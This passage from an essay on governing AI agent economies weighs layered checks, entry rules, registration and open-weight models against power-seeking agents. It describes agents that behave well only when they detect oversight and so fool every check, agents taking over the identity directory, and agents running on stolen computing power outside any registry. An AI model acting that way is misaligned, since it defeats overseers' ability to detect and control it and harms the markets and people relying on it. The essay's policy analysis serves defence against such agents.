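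Another reply is that no single test has to catch everything. Suppose a market uses three checks, each of which misses 20% of power-seekers. Only 0.8% of power-seekers get past all three if the misses are independent, but 20% do if the same agents fool every check. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that layers of defence work well only if their failures are largely unrelated. An agent that behaves well whenever it detects oversight could pass every check for the same reason, so more tests of the same kind would help little.

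Restricting access, wiping memory and limiting market share avoid part of this problem, because they apply to every agent, whether or not anyone suspects it. An agent that secretly wants to control a firm's accounts still can't if its role doesn't allow it. These measures don't require anyone to tell dangerous agents from harmless ones, so they would also restrict many harmless agents.

### Do entry rules protect incumbents?

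Certificates, insurance and deposits cost large deployers less per agent. If certifying a design costs $50,000, a firm that runs 1,000 copies pays $50 per copy, while a firm that runs ten pays $5,000 per copy. Smaller firms may leave, and the remaining ones may grow large enough to benefit from seeking control. A rule that reduced the share of power-seekers among entrants could therefore make power-seeking more profitable for the agents admitted.

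Tomašev and colleagues suggest making disclosure rules lighter for small firms and letting licensed private auditors compete to certify agents. Competition could lower the price of a certificate, but a deployer may choose the most lenient auditor unless a regulator checks the auditors. Deposits that increase with the power at stake would also help. A small firm whose agent orders office supplies for one client would pay very little, while the owner of an agent that thousands of suppliers depend on would pay much more.

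Whoever runs the directory of identities can also decide who gets to trade. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of this central system and use it against others. They call for keeping the overseers accountable but offer no detailed solution beyond that. A market could reduce the risk by having one body register agents, another hear complaints and a third impose penalties, though this would slow decisions.

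### What about models that anyone can download?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it controlled the only copies, but a developer can't take back an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

Market-level rules still apply to open-weight models. To control other people's business, an agent needs access to their accounts, and banks, platforms and clients can require a registered identity whatever model the agent runs on. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that governments might outlaw dealings with unregistered agents.

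Without such a ban, agents might sort themselves into two markets. Suppose registration and its rules cost honest agents 10% of their income and power-seekers 30%, while the unregistered market pays 20% less. Honest agents would earn more by registering, and power-seekers would earn more by staying out. Cautious customers could avoid many power-seekers by hiring only registered agents. But power-seekers would be concentrated in the unregistered market, where low prices would still attract some customers, and agents there might still affect everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want countries to agree on common standards, so that no country becomes a safe haven for dangerous agents.

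Registration would have no effect on an agent that runs on stolen computing power and needs no customers. The owners of the computers would have to find and delete its copies.
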